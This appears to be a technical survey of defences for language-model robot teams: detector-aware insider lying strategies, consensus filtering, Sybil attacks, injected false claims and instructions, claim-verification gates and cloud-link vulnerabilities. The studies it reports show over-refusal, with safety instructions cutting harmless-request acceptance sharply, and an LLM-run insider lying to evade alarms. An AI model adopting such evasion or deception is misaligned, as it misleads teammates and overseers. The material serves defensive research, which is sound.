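A false record can have three outcomes. If nobody checks it, the whole error stays in the map. If a neighbour checks it without triggering an alarm, averaging the two readings halves the error. If the check triggers an alarm, the map drops the cell. For a lie that is wrong by δ points, the expected damage is roughly

damage = (1 − q) × δ + q × (1 − d) × δ/2

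where d is the probability that a check of this lie triggers an alarm. The paper's exact version also subtracts the error that ordinary noise would have caused. The lie costs the insider

extra alarms = q × (d − 0.05)

because 5% of honest records would trigger an alarm as well.

Anand and Pappas then look for the plan that maximises the total expected damage while keeping the total expected extra alarms within a fixed budget. For each record, the insider chooses the probability of telling a lie of each possible size. Both totals change in proportion to these probabilities, so this is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Its solution gives an upper limit on the damage from cells that the insider measures first.

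Applying the paper's formulas to its settings gives the damage that one extra alarm buys:

| Share of records checked | Damage per alarm, largest lies | Damage per alarm, very small lies |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 189 points | 61 points |
| 65% | 55 points | 24 points |
| 95% | 5 points | 11 points |

The largest and smallest lies do equal damage per alarm at the 89% checking rate mentioned earlier. Above that rate, a large lie almost always gets its cell dropped, while a very small one usually passes the check and leaves half its error in the cell. Medium-sized lies are a poor choice for an attacker because they are big enough to trigger alarms but do less damage than the largest ones.

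When a neighbour has already measured a cell, the insider can also see that reading and report a value up to about 6.8 points away from it, which moves the average by about 3.4 points without triggering either detector. The overall limit allows for this by adding about 6.6 points for each such cell.

### Tests with a lying robot

To test the limit, Anand and Pappas programmed an insider to follow the theory's strategy. They gave it four alarm budgets and ran each one ten times against both kinds of team. The table shows the average error the insider added and the theoretical limit.

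| Alarm budget | Error, fixed program | Limit, fixed program | Error, language models | Extra alarms caused, language models | Limit for those alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 63 | 84 | 20 | 0.43 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 86 | 122 | 59 | 0.83 | 55 |
| 1 | 118 | 216 | 65 | 1.37 | 118 |
| 2 | 278 | 582 | 99 | 3.83 | 279 |

The language-model robots limited the damage better because they checked more. They also made the insider exceed its alarm budget every time. Two neighbours re-measured the same lie in 12% of cases, which could trigger two alarms where the insider had planned for one. The insider had also budgeted only for alarms from the first detector, not from the one that adds up discrepancies.

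With a budget of 0.5, the average error of 59 points is slightly above the limit of 55, but the difference is well within the uncertainty of ten runs. A more important weakness is that the researchers calculated these limits after each experiment, using the number of checks and alarms that had occurred. An operator cannot know those numbers in advance for a language-model team, because the robots vary so much in how often they check.

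An insider run by a language model exceeded its alarm budget by much more, causing at least ten extra alarms whatever the limit. It had access to the alarm thresholds and a count of the alarms it had already caused. Large lies do the most damage, and between 90% and 98% of its lies were at the ends of the scale. But it lied on nearly every record instead of rarely, so the team would have caught it quickly.

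The limit covers only the accuracy of cells that remain in the map. An insider that did not need to avoid raising alarms could try to get cells dropped, leaving gaps in the team's map. The robots kept trust scores for their neighbours but did not use them, so an insider that raised alarms could keep reporting.

### Saving checks for the end

Each entry in the survey map is labelled with its author's name, which normally helps the team. The labels also let the insider count how many measurements its neighbours have used, so it knows when they can no longer check its reports.

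Anand and Pappas propose a deadline for new records, with each robot saving some measurements to use as checks afterwards. If neighbour j saves Rⱼ checks and has at most Eⱼ records to choose from, every record's chance of a check is at least

1 − e^(−sum of Rⱼ/Eⱼ)

If two neighbours each have six records waiting, saving five checks each guarantees every record about an 81% chance of being checked, but this would use up all the robots' spare measurements. Under any schedule, if the insider can make ten records after its neighbours have used their other measurements, the neighbours need at least eight saved checks between them to give every record an 80% chance.

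The experiments did not include this rule, and it would need changes for a warehouse. The cells in the survey have fixed values, so two widely different readings point to a lie or a faulty sensor. In a warehouse, two readings of aisle 4 may differ only because the forklift has left. The map would therefore need to record the time of each reading as well as its source, and a check would have to follow soon after the original report to show whether that report was true.

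## Defences against a robot that lies to its team

A robot under an attacker's control can send false reports with a valid certificate, so its teammates need protection that does not depend on knowing who sent a message. Researchers understand this problem best when the reports are numerical. Robots that share an estimate, such as the distance to an obstacle, can settle on a reasonable value without working out which of them is lying.

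### Agreeing on a number

Suppose the warehouse now has five robots, and each estimates how many metres along aisle 4 a fallen pallet lies. In the simplest scheme, each robot repeatedly replaces its estimate with the average of its own value and those of its neighbours (the robots it can hear). LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) point out in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* that a single robot can pull the team to any value by choosing that value as its estimate and never changing it.

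Their alternative is the Weighted-Mean Subsequence Reduced algorithm, or W-MSR. The operator first chooses F, the largest number of lying robots the team should tolerate. In each round, a robot discards the F highest received values above its own and the F lowest below its own. If there are fewer than F values on either side, it discards all the values on that side. It then averages the remaining values with its own.

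Take a robot whose own estimate is 10 and whose neighbours report 9, 10, 11 and 50, with F = 1. It discards 50 and 9, which gives

(10 + 10 + 11) ÷ 3 ≈ 10.3

A plain average of all five values would be 18. The robot has also discarded a 9 from an honest robot, which makes little difference here. But the filter would still discard the 50 if it were correct, for example if only the fifth robot had seen a forklift push the pallet to the far end of the aisle. W-MSR protects a team from one wrong outlier by ignoring outliers in general, so it is a poor way to handle warnings that only one robot can give.

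LeBlanc and colleagues prove that, in any network, the honest robots' values stay within their starting range if no honest robot has more than F liars among its neighbours. A liar can still influence where in that range the team ends up. Suppose two honest robots, A and B, estimate 8 and 10, and a liar, C, always reports 50. A drops C's value and moves to 9, while B drops both values it hears and stays at 10. Over the following rounds A approaches 10, so C has pushed the result to the top of the honest range but not beyond it.

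### How well connected the team must be

Robots can stay in a safe range and still fail to agree. If A and B are out of radio range of each other and can hear only C, each discards C's value every time, even if C is honest, and never moves. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) describes the same failure in robot networks whose links are too sparse.

Having many links does not guarantee agreement either. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight robots in two groups of four, where every robot hears its own group and two robots from the other. If one group starts at 10, the other starts at 20, and F = 2, each robot drops both values from the other group as extreme. The groups never agree, even though no robot is lying.

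The exact condition is that the network must be (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. This means that for any two groups of robots with no member in common, at least one of the following holds:

- every robot in the first group hears at least F + 1 robots outside that group
- every robot in the second group hears at least F + 1 robots outside that group
- at least F + 1 robots, counted across both groups, each hear F + 1 robots outside their own group

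A robot may discard F values on either side, so it needs to hear from F + 1 outside robots to be sure that it keeps at least one of their values. The team needs F + 1 robots that meet this requirement, because F of them may be lying. Three robots that can all hear one another meet the condition for F = 1.

LeBlanc and colleagues prove that W-MSR always reaches agreement under this condition, and can fail without it, when the team has at most F liars and each liar tells all its neighbours the same thing. They consider it natural to assume that liars do this when messages are broadcast, but a sender on a point-to-point network can tell each neighbour something different. DDS can send each subscriber a separate copy of a message, so the operator of a warehouse that uses it should probably prepare for liars that send different messages to different robots. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of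 Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives a stronger condition that is enough in that case, called (2F + 1)-robustness, which requires that of any two separate groups, at least one contains a robot that hears 2F + 1 robots outside its group. Five robots that can all hear each other meet this condition for one liar.

Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022) gave W-MSR's mathematics an unusually thorough check in *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*. They verified its conditions with Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. However, an operator cannot determine the right value of F from a proof.

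### One robot with many names

An attacker can defeat the count of liars by inventing more robots, which is known as a Sybil attack. Suppose the robot that reports 50 also joins the team under two other names and reports 50 under each. With F = 1, the robot in the example drops one 50 and the 9, and its new estimate is

(10 + 10 + 11 + 50 + 50) ÷ 5 = 26.2

The operator could raise F to 3, but the attacker could then add a fourth name. A higher F also requires a better-connected network.

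Certificates should prevent most of this, because an insider cannot sign new ones. But software that counts certificates can still count one robot several times. In the earlier permissions example, robot C holds the keys for four enclaves, so an attacker who controls its computer has four valid identities. The estimation software needs a list of which identities belong to which physical robot.

*Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) describes a method for detecting spoofers in teams that do not distribute keys. It runs on commercial Wi-Fi radios. A radio signal reaches the receiver directly and by reflection from walls and objects, and the resulting pattern depends on where the transmitter is. If several supposed robots produce the same pattern, they are probably one transmitter. In tests with flying robots serving robots on the ground, the method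 detected more than 96% of spoofers. The paper also derives limits on how much an attack could disturb coverage tasks, such as positioning drones to serve clients on the ground.

A detection rate of 96% leaves a gap that an attacker can exploit by trying more often. If the attacker invents ten names and the method catches each one independently with a probability of 0.96, the chance that at least one gets through is

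1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%

With the attacker's real robot, that makes two liars, one more than F = 1 allows. The detections may not be independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

*Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) argues that methods which passively observe signals need bulky equipment with several antennas to capture enough detail. Its system, ScatterID, needs only one antenna. The robot carries small tags that reflect the incoming signal in turn, creating extra signal paths for the robot to compare.

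Because of radio noise, any such method can offer only probable protection. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) claims a firm guarantee with a different method. Copies of an existing robot's identity all share that robot's digital signature, so an algorithm can treat them as one type, however many there are. The method needs the signatures that Gil and colleagues wanted to avoid, but a warehouse with SROS2 already has them.

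Radio fingerprints may also be hard to use in an ordinary warehouse. If the robots communicate through a Wi-Fi access point, B receives every message from the access point's antenna, so it can't learn anything about the sender from the pattern. The access point would have to check the fingerprints instead. None of these methods helps against one robot that lies under its own name.

### Why sentences have no median

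W-MSR sorts numbers, but the planners in a language-model team mostly exchange sentences such as "aisle 4 is clear". Software could convert that claim to 1 for clear or 0 for blocked. However, if honest robots disagree, any result between 0 and 1 counts as safe, and a value such as 0.6 does not help B decide whether to enter the aisle.

A majority vote would produce a yes or a no, but it helps only if several robots have looked at the aisle, and often only one has. Anand and Pappas's survey robots had this problem with numerical readings too, since most cells in their map had only one or two. The software would also have to determine which sentences count as votes on the same question. "Aisle 6 looks fine", for example, could mean that the floor is dry or that the supervisor has reopened the aisle.

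Votes are also worth less if the voters make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three planners wrongly believes a false report 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong in

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of cases. If all three run the same model, read the same line in the shared context and always err together, the vote is wrong 10% of the time and two of the planners have added nothing. Real teams probably fall somewhere between these extremes.

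Results from Huang and colleagues suggest that a vote would have done little to stop their attacks. When an outside attacker targeted a team using peer dialogue, every robot eventually adopted the false claim, with all three models and in all three tasks. A majority vote at that point would have unanimously confirmed the claim. The robots had been reading each other's messages, so the result does not show that identical models make identical errors, though such errors would have the same effect on a vote.

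### The Claim Provenance and Verification Gate

Huang and colleagues therefore check the evidence for each claim. Their software, the Claim Provenance and Verification Gate (CPV Gate), examines messages before a planner reads them. In peer dialogue and plan-first dialogue, it checks the messages robots send each other. When a central planner takes feedback, the gate checks the reports that go into that planner's prompt.

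The gate takes in the message and its metadata, and returns a policy decision, a verification state, the type of claim, and a reference to supporting evidence if there is any. The evidence can be a robot's own inspection or verified information from the central planner. The table lists the four verification states, with an example of how each might apply when robot B receives the message "aisle 4 is clear".

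| State | Possible situation in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Verified | A recent scan of aisle 4 supports the message |
| Requires local check | A teammate reports it without evidence, and someone needs to look |
| Unverified | The claim goes back to something a visitor told robot A |
| Contradictory | B's own scanner shows a forklift in the aisle |

The version of the gate that Huang and colleagues tested passes on every message, but puts a warning in front of those it has not verified. The warning is that the message is not conclusive evidence that, for example, a task is complete, an area is clear or someone has given approval. B's planner still reads the claim and makes the decision.

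Across six tests, the average violation rate fell from 70.0% to 36.6%. The table gives each test's result and the number of different unsafe actions, totalled over three runs.

| Arrangement and task | Attacker | Violation rate without the gate | With the gate | Unsafe actions without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer dialogue, warehouse patrol | Outside | 93.3% | 44.4% | 16 | 8 |
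| Peer dialogue, warehouse patrol | Insider | 100.0% | 55.6% | 15 | 10 |
| Plan-first dialogue, air-ground patrol | Outside | 87.5% | 37.5% | 21 | 9 |
| Plan-first dialogue, air-ground patrol | Insider | 66.7% | 54.2% | 16 | 13 |
| Planner with feedback, item matching | Outside | 33.3% | 11.1% | 6 | 2 |
| Planner with feedback, item matching | Insider | 38.9% | 16.7% | 7 | 3 |

The gate clearly helped against the outside attacker but was much weaker against an insider, whose violation rate stayed above 50% in two of the three arrangements. In plan-first dialogue, the gate prevented only three of 16 unsafe actions, which could easily be due to chance. In peer dialogue, the insider's violation rate fell by 44 percentage points, but the team still committed ten of 15 possible unsafe actions.

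Huang and colleagues did not test the gate together with digital signatures, which would probably not have stopped an insider with valid credentials.

The evidence is also limited, because all six tests used one model, Qwen3, with safety rules in its prompt, and each arrangement ran only one task. The planner with feedback had the lowest rates after the gate was added, but it also had the lowest rates before, and its task, item matching, is the one in which robots can inspect what they are told about.

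When an insider attacked the warehouse patrol, robots repeated the false claim in 38.9% of cases with the gate and 0% without it, even though violations fell with the gate. Huang and colleagues think the robots were passing on the claim while marking it as unverified. That would be good behaviour, so a monitor that only searches for repeated claims could raise an alarm over a team that is handling them correctly.

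A larger concern is how often the gate gives a warning. Only 92 of its 610 decisions in these tests (15%) marked a message as verified. If it treats ordinary traffic the same way, planners will see the warning on most messages and may learn little from it or stop acting on true reports. The published results cover only teams under attack, so they do not show how much normal work the gate would delay.

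Huang and colleagues want each claim to include its type (such as observation, suggestion or approval), its supporting evidence and what it applies to, as well as its source and age. Robot A would then have to send "aisle 4 is clear" as an observation with a scan attached, or report that it is repeating what a visitor said. An insider could still attach a forged scan, so a second robot would sometimes have to go to the aisle and check.

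### When to check, reroute or carry on

Sending a robot to check a report takes time, and *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* examines how a team can do it without stopping work. The study starts after a language model that manages the warehouse has accepted a false report of obstacles, which the attacker presented as coming from a safety authority. If every robot plans around the obstacles, even robots whose routes do not cross them may have to make way for robots that change course.

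The proposed defence, Verify-Adapt-Hold, keeps reported obstacles in a provisional list and never writes them to the trusted map. A second language model then assigns each robot a role without receiving the attacker's original message, which reduces the chance that the same wording will mislead it too. Verifying robots drive to where they can see the reported obstacles. Adapting robots temporarily detour around them. Holding robots continue on their existing routes rather than stopping to wait.

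The choice between adapting and holding depends mainly on timing. Suppose C needs eight steps to get within sight of the reported obstacle. A would reach the obstacle in 12 steps, and C will have looked by then, so A can hold. B would reach it in five steps, so B has to adapt. If C finds the floor clear, the software removes the obstacle from the list and B's detour can become shorter. A scan by any passing robot also counts as a check.

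Reports about places that no robot needs to cross can wait until the deliveries are finished. But if a reported obstacle seals off a drop-off point, that delivery can't finish until a robot has checked the report, so the software sends an idle robot or, if there is none, one of the stuck robots.

The experiments used a simulated warehouse of 48 by 28 cells with three, six, nine or 12 robots, and ran each combination of team size and type of false report 15 times. Both language-model roles used gpt-oss-120b. The main measure compares the extra distance the robots travel with the extra distance they would travel if they simply believed the report:

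containment = 1 − (extra distance with the defence ÷ extra distance when believing the report)

The table shows the ratio inside the brackets, so 0 means no extra travel and 1 means the defence adds as much travel as the lie does. In the comparison method, the team sends the fewest robots needed to see every reported obstacle and halts the rest until those robots have finished.

| False report | Robots | Verify-Adapt-Hold | Check everything first |
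|---|---|---|---|
| Single blocked cells on some routes | 3 | 0.00 | 4.89 |
| Single blocked cells on some routes | 12 | 0.04 | 2.16 |
| A row of blocked cells on every route | 3 | 1.65 | 6.49 |
| A row of blocked cells on every route | 12 | 0.17 | 1.05 |
| Mixed, including irrelevant obstacles | 3 | 0.40 | 17.60 |
| Mixed, including irrelevant obstacles | 12 | 0.05 | 4.87 |

Checking everything first always added more travel than believing the lie. Verify-Adapt-Hold nearly always added less than believing it, but not when the false report affected every route for a team of three robots, the size of the team in the warehouse example. In that case, one robot inspected while the other two waited or rerouted, and the team's extra travel was 65% greater than if it had believed the attacker.

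A team that believed the false report that drop-off points were sealed off could not finish the task, so the containment score does not apply here. Verify-Adapt-Hold was fastest with three or 12 robots. With six or nine, the comparison method finished sooner because it inspected the reportedly sealed points straight away.

The travel figures favour Verify-Adapt-Hold because they exclude travel after the last delivery, and this method postpones some of its inspections until then. Every reported obstacle in the experiments was false, so a team that ignored all reports would have a perfect containment score of 1. Verify-Adapt-Hold did not ignore them, since its robots looked at 98% to 100% of the reported cells in tests with 12 robots. The experiments did not include warnings that were true or partly true, which the study leaves to future work.

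The study also did not test the opposite lie, which hides an obstacle or a closure. If a visitor claims that restocking in aisle 6 has finished, the aisle is still closed in the trusted plan, so the robots are safe if they all keep following it. Sending one of them to look may not settle the question, because an empty aisle doesn't prove that the supervisor has reopened it. The team needs the supervisor's authorisation more than a robot's observation.

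The method also relies on honest inspectors, and every scan in the simulation showed the true state of the floor. If C were the insider and were assigned to verify, it could confirm its own lie. An operator could require two robots to agree before clearing an obstacle from the list, but the robots would have to travel more.

### Rules that apply whatever the planner believes

All these defences try to stop false claims from misleading a planner. Another approach is to limit what each robot can do, since some false claims will get through. A guard program on robot B, separate from its planner, checks every planned action against a set of rules and blocks any action that breaks one.

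RoboGuard is a system of this kind. According to Huang and colleagues, it enforces safety rules that depend on context, using temporal logic and control synthesis while the robot is running. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. Control synthesis means computing behaviour that satisfies such statements. A rule for the warehouse could be written as

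always (aisle 6 is closed → robot B is not in aisle 6)

Huang and colleagues also mention RoboSafe and SafePlan. RoboSafe blocks hazardous actions during execution or makes the robot plan again. SafePlan checks instructions and plans in advance, but it relies partly on a language model's reasoning, so a persuasive message might mislead it too.

A strictly enforced rule can still fail if the information it relies on is false. The rule for aisle 6 applies only while the aisle is closed. If the guard reads the closure from the shared context, a false claim that the aisle has reopened switches the rule off. The guard should instead take the closure from the supervisor's signed order and the robot's position from sensors that other robots cannot write to.

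Such a guard would suit several of the tasks that Huang and colleagues used. In both patrol tasks, every unsafe action is a robot leaving its zone. Neither attacker in the study can alter the low-level control software, so a fixed boundary enforced on each robot should prevent all of these actions, however many robots believe the false claim. In the hospital, a guard could keep cameras off in private areas. The researchers tested only the CPV Gate and safety rules in the prompt, not this kind of guard.

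Limits on movement don't prevent harm in item matching, where a robot can send a false report or approve the wrong handover. A guard could require an inspection record before each approval, but that record could also be false. Fixed rules also get in the way of legitimate changes. If a patrol robot breaks down, someone with the authority to move the boundary must do so before another robot can cover its zone.

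An insider with full control of robot C could switch off C's guard, but the guards on A and B would still work. This is a good reason to install a guard on every robot and not only at the central planner.

### What suspicion costs

A robot that treats every message as a possible trick is hard to fool but also hard to work with. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski et al., 2025) measures this trade-off in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven language-model agents. The agents work on a research task until an attacker sends one of them instructions intended to destroy the laboratory. That agent may pass the instructions on, and the attack succeeds if any agent orders the laboratory's robot to carry out the dangerous step.

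The researchers tested two kinds of defence. The first is a set of safety instructions for every agent to watch for manipulation. The second, called "vaccines", gives an agent invented memories of receiving a malicious message and handling it safely. Each kind has a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also warns the others.

The researchers measured cooperation by giving individual agents unusual but harmless requests and counting how often the agents complied. The table shows the averages for five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

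| Defence | Runs in which the attack failed | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccines | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccines | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Safety instructions stopped some attacks, but they also made the agents refuse harmless requests much more often. The vaccines did not have this effect. Peigné and colleagues warn of a general trade-off between security and cooperation, but these results support that warning much better for the instructions than for the vaccines.

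The defences' effects differed widely between models, which the averages do not show. With active instructions, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o resisted every attack but accepted only 16.7% of the harmless requests, down from 91.7%. With a passive vaccine, it also resisted every attack and was no less cooperative, but GPT-4o mini failed in half of the runs with or without that vaccine. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, both kinds of instructions made the attack more likely to succeed. An operator therefore has to test a defence on the model that the robots run, and test it again after changing the model.

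These agents exchanged text in a simulation, and the attacks were instructions, not false observations. Peigné and colleagues also acknowledge that compliance with odd requests is only a rough measure of teamwork. Still, warehouse robots get plenty of unusual but harmless requests, such as leaving a crate by the door because the bay is being painted. If a defence made the team refuse half of them, the supervisor would soon turn it off.

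More specific rules may avoid some of this drawback. Huang and colleagues wrote safety rules for each robot task, naming the limits the robots had to respect. The models' average score for handling unsafe requests rose from 65.5 to 91.4 out of 100, while their scores for ordinary collaboration and correctly formatted replies changed by less than half a point. The two studies used different models and tests, and Huang and colleagues did not test unusual requests, so the comparison is only suggestive. One plausible explanation is that exact prohibitions make a robot less likely to treat other requests as suspect.

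## Planning in the cloud: what crosses the link and what can go wrong

Robot teams often leave part of their planning to a remote computer, because large models need more memory and processing power than most robots carry. The robots send observations over the link and receive decisions. An attacker on the link or the remote computer can influence the team without deceiving any of the robots' own planners.

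### Remote planners, remote VLAs and local models

A planning model in the cloud assigns each robot a task, and the robot's own software works out how to do it. For example, the model might send robot A to bay 2, while local programs choose the route, avoid obstacles and turn the wheels. The model can take several seconds to answer because the robot does not need it for each movement.

A remote VLA is much more closely involved in the robot's movement. It runs on a policy server and returns a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk. LeRobot, an open-source robotics library from the AI company Hugging Face, supports this arrangement. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* (2025) describes a client program on the robot that sends observations and carries out one chunk while the server computes the next. In Hugging Face's tests, this roughly halved the time to complete a task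 compared with waiting for each chunk, with a similar success rate.

A local model runs on the robot itself, which LeRobot also supports. The example in Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)* ends the run after 30 seconds.

| Arrangement | What returns over the link | What the robot can do if the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remote planner | An assignment, such as "go to bay 2" | Finish the assignment with its own software |
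| Remote VLA | A chunk of perhaps 10 to 50 movements | Finish the chunk |
| Local model | Nothing | Keep working |

The documentation of openEuler, an open-source operating system project, describes a robot system that can either run its model in a single process or send prepared sensor data to a cloud computer. In the second mode, the movements come back over a ROS topic. An operator should restrict access to that topic as tightly as access to the wheel commands.

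FogROS is a more general tool for moving ROS programs to the cloud. The first version, described in *FogROS* (2021), set up a secure channel automatically and added little delay compared with the time saved by using powerful cloud computers. Some simple tasks gained little from the cloud, which is a good reason to keep them on the robot and have less traffic to protect. *FogROS2* (2022) reports that the ROS 2 version cut the network delay for images by 97% compared with the first.

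### One request from the warehouse to the cloud

Suppose the supervisor types an instruction to fetch a crate from aisle 4 and take it to bay 2. Robot A sends the edge server its camera images, position and battery level over Wi-Fi. If the traffic is unencrypted, an eavesdropper can watch the warehouse through A's camera. An impostor edge server could collect the same data and send any command that A accepts. DDS security would stop both, but not an attacker who has taken over the real edge server.

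The edge server then sends the prompt to the model's provider, along with an account key, a secret that identifies the paying customer. The prompt may include part of the map and the task list. Anyone who steals the key can run requests at the operator's expense, so the operator should store it only on the edge server, not on the robots.

This connection normally uses TLS, the encryption that secure websites use. TLS hides the prompt from eavesdroppers, but they can still see the size and timing of each request and perhaps guess when the robots are busy. TLS also lets the edge server check that it has reached the real provider. An impostor can pass as the provider only if the server skips that check or trusts the wrong certificate.

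Some companies configure their computers to trust a gateway that decrypts and inspects outgoing traffic. The gateway can read every prompt and alter every plan, so an attacker who controls it has much the same power over the robot team as an attacker at the cloud provider.

The provider's computer has to decrypt the prompt before the model can process it. An attacker there who alters a remote planner's plans can only make the robots perform actions from their predefined list, such as taking every crate to the wrong bay. A compromised policy server can choose individual movements, so it could drive an arm into a shelf.

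When the plan returns, the edge server turns it into a command for A. Before moving, A should check that the command came from the edge server, answers a current request and contains only permitted actions. It should also check its own sensors, because a command can pass those checks and still send A towards a person.

### What the provider learns

TLS does not protect data from the provider. An operator can reduce what the provider sees by having the edge server describe images in words, as in the single-robot design that Nagaraja and colleagues analysed. The images stay in the building, but a sentence such as "two people are restocking aisle 6" still reveals what the staff are doing.

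The edge server can also replace names with labels. It might send "location 7" instead of "bay 2, medical supplies" and translate the answer back. This removes information the planner may need, such as which rooms are private, so the operator has to test whether the plans get worse. The contract with the provider also matters, especially its terms on how long the provider keeps prompts, who can read them and whether it trains models on them.

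A remote VLA needs the images themselves, so descriptions and labels are little help. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Inference*, the tutorial for LeRobot's policy server, uses two 1920 by 1080 pixel cameras in its example. One uncompressed colour image from each camera makes about 12 megabytes together. An operator who wants to keep such images private should run the policy server on site.

Images can leave the robot even when the model runs locally. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) describes a deployment mode called sentry that records continuously and uploads the recordings to the company's online hub. Operators choose this mode themselves, but someone who picked a local model for privacy could easily overlook the upload.

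### How far a robot moves on one reply

A chunk commits the robot to a certain amount of movement unless something interrupts it:

time covered by a chunk = number of actions ÷ actions per second

A reply containing 50 actions, run at 50 per second, takes one second to carry out. A robot driving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 1.5 metres in that time.

In normal operation, LeRobot's client does not wait for the chunk to run out. It sends a new observation when the queue of remaining actions falls below a set fraction of a full chunk. To avoid a pause, the reply has to arrive within

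time for a reply = fraction × number of actions ÷ actions per second

The tutorial lists defaults of 50 actions and a fraction of 0.7, and gives 10 to 50 actions as typical. The table shows what these values mean for the robot driving at 1.5 metres per second.

| Actions per chunk | Actions per second | Time covered | Distance | Time for a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0.2 s | 0.3 m | 0.14 s |
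| 50 | 50 | 1.0 s | 1.5 m | 0.7 s |
| 50 | 30 | 1.7 s | 2.5 m | 1.2 s |

Short chunks limit how far one bad reply can move the robot, but also make it easier to stall. Hugging Face measured a round trip of less than 0.1 seconds on its local network, running the small model SmolVLA on a fast graphics card. With ten-action chunks, an attacker could make the robot start pausing by adding only about 0.05 seconds to that round trip.

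Late chunks can also cause jerky movements or sudden changes of strategy, according to Hugging Face's *Real-Time Chunking (RTC)*, which describes a method for smoothing them out. Smoothing helps, but the robot is still acting on an old camera image.

To save work, the policy server also skips a new observation, including its image, if the robot's joints have barely moved since the last one it used, unless the client marks the new one as essential. Hugging Face acknowledges that this test does not detect changes in the surroundings, such as an object that someone has moved. If a forklift entered the scene while the robot's joints were nearly still, the server might therefore not react at once.

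Combining chunks can also be dangerous. When a new chunk overlaps the actions remaining from the old one, LeRobot can replace those actions or blend them with the new ones. Suppose the old chunk steers the robot 20 degrees left around a pallet and the new one steers it 20 degrees right. Either is safe alone, but an equal blend steers the robot straight into the pallet. A safety check therefore has to examine the blended movement as well as each incoming chunk.

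For these reasons, the robot needs a local controller that can stop it in the middle of a chunk, such as one wired directly to a laser scanner.

### Replayed and late plans

An attacker can replay an old plan, just like an old status report, and the plan's signature will still be valid. TLS prevents an outsider from inserting the old plan into a new connection, but a compromised gateway or server that handles decrypted plans can still replay it.

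Robot B can detect the replay if it puts a new random number in each request and the edge server includes that number in its signed reply. B then accepts one reply to its latest request and rejects everything else. This also handles plans that arrive out of order, for example when the supervisor changes the destination to bay 3 and the earlier plan for bay 2 arrives last.

A genuine plan can still arrive too late to be safe. B should therefore also require that

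time now − time of the observation ≤ time limit

B can measure both times on its own clock, so nobody can keep a plan valid for longer by tampering with the server's clock. The time of the observation is a better starting point than the time of the plan, because a slow planner can produce a new plan from an old image.

The right time limit depends on the command. An assignment to deliver a crate might reasonably stay valid for several minutes, but a chunk of movements should expire within about a second. If the limit is too short, ordinary network congestion will make robots reject good plans.

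A robot still needs to check its surroundings on arrival, even if its plan has an expiry time. Suppose B photographs aisle 4 and receives a plan four seconds later. The plan would pass a ten-second limit, but if the photo is 30 seconds old by the time B reaches the aisle, B should look again at the entrance before driving in.

The provider's model does not normally sign its plans, so the edge server has to check and then sign them. A compromised edge server could sign a fresh, harmful plan, and neither the random number nor the time limit would stop it.

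### When the link fails

A wheeled robot that loses its link can usually stop where it is. Sabouri rates recovery from a failure as trivial for wheeled robots, complex for four-legged ones and impossible for drones, which are likely to crash. A delay of 50 milliseconds would not affect a wheeled robot but can make a four-legged one miss a step on the stairs and fall. Balance control therefore has to run on the robot itself, so that it can move into a stable stance and wait if the link is lost.

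Stopping immediately is not always the safest response, because a robot that stops in front of a fire exit creates a new hazard. If its route is already reserved and its own sensors show the way is clear, the robot could drive slowly to a marked waiting place instead.

In a team, the response also depends on which link has failed. If the warehouse loses its internet connection, the edge server can still reserve routes while A, B and C finish their current deliveries. If C loses its Wi-Fi, it cannot reserve any more floor cells. The edge server should keep C's existing reservations, because C is probably standing on one of those cells. Software that treats a disconnected robot as absent could send B into C.

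An attacker can cause such a failure, for example by jamming the Wi-Fi, and encryption doesn't prevent this. The fallback should therefore be no easier to attack than normal operation. If a robot switches to an unencrypted connection when the secure one fails, the attacker only has to block the secure one. Similarly, if the backup model is easier to mislead than the main one, an attacker can block the connection to force the robot to use it.

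When the link returns, the robot should discard any waiting commands and send a new observation. If the server has restarted, the robot may also have to wait for the model to load. *Async Inference*, a guide from the robot maker Trossen Robotics, notes that a large VLA takes one to two minutes to load when the first client connects, so a robot holding a heavy crate may have to keep it steady for that long.

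### The flaw in LeRobot's policy server

NIST's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) describes a serious flaw in how LeRobot's policy server handles the data it has to accept from other machines. The server and the robot's client did not authenticate each other or use TLS, and they decoded incoming data with pickle, a format for storing Python objects. Pickle data can contain instructions that Python carries out while rebuilding the objects. An attacker who could reach the server over the network could therefore run code on it without a password.

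The flaw could let a machine posing as a robot take over the policy server, or one posing as the server take over a robot. An attacker who already controlled robot C could in principle take over the server and then robot A, if A used the same server.

The example server in Hugging Face's tutorial accepts connections only from its own computer. An operator who wants a robot to connect from another machine has to change this, which makes the flaw reachable over the network. Hugging Face explains how to make the change but mentions neither authentication nor encryption. The client also specifies which model the server loads, so a stranger who can connect could probably choose the model.

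According to GCVE (2026), the flaw affects all versions through 0.5.1. Its severity is 9.3 out of 10 on the newer of two scoring systems and 9.8 on the older one.

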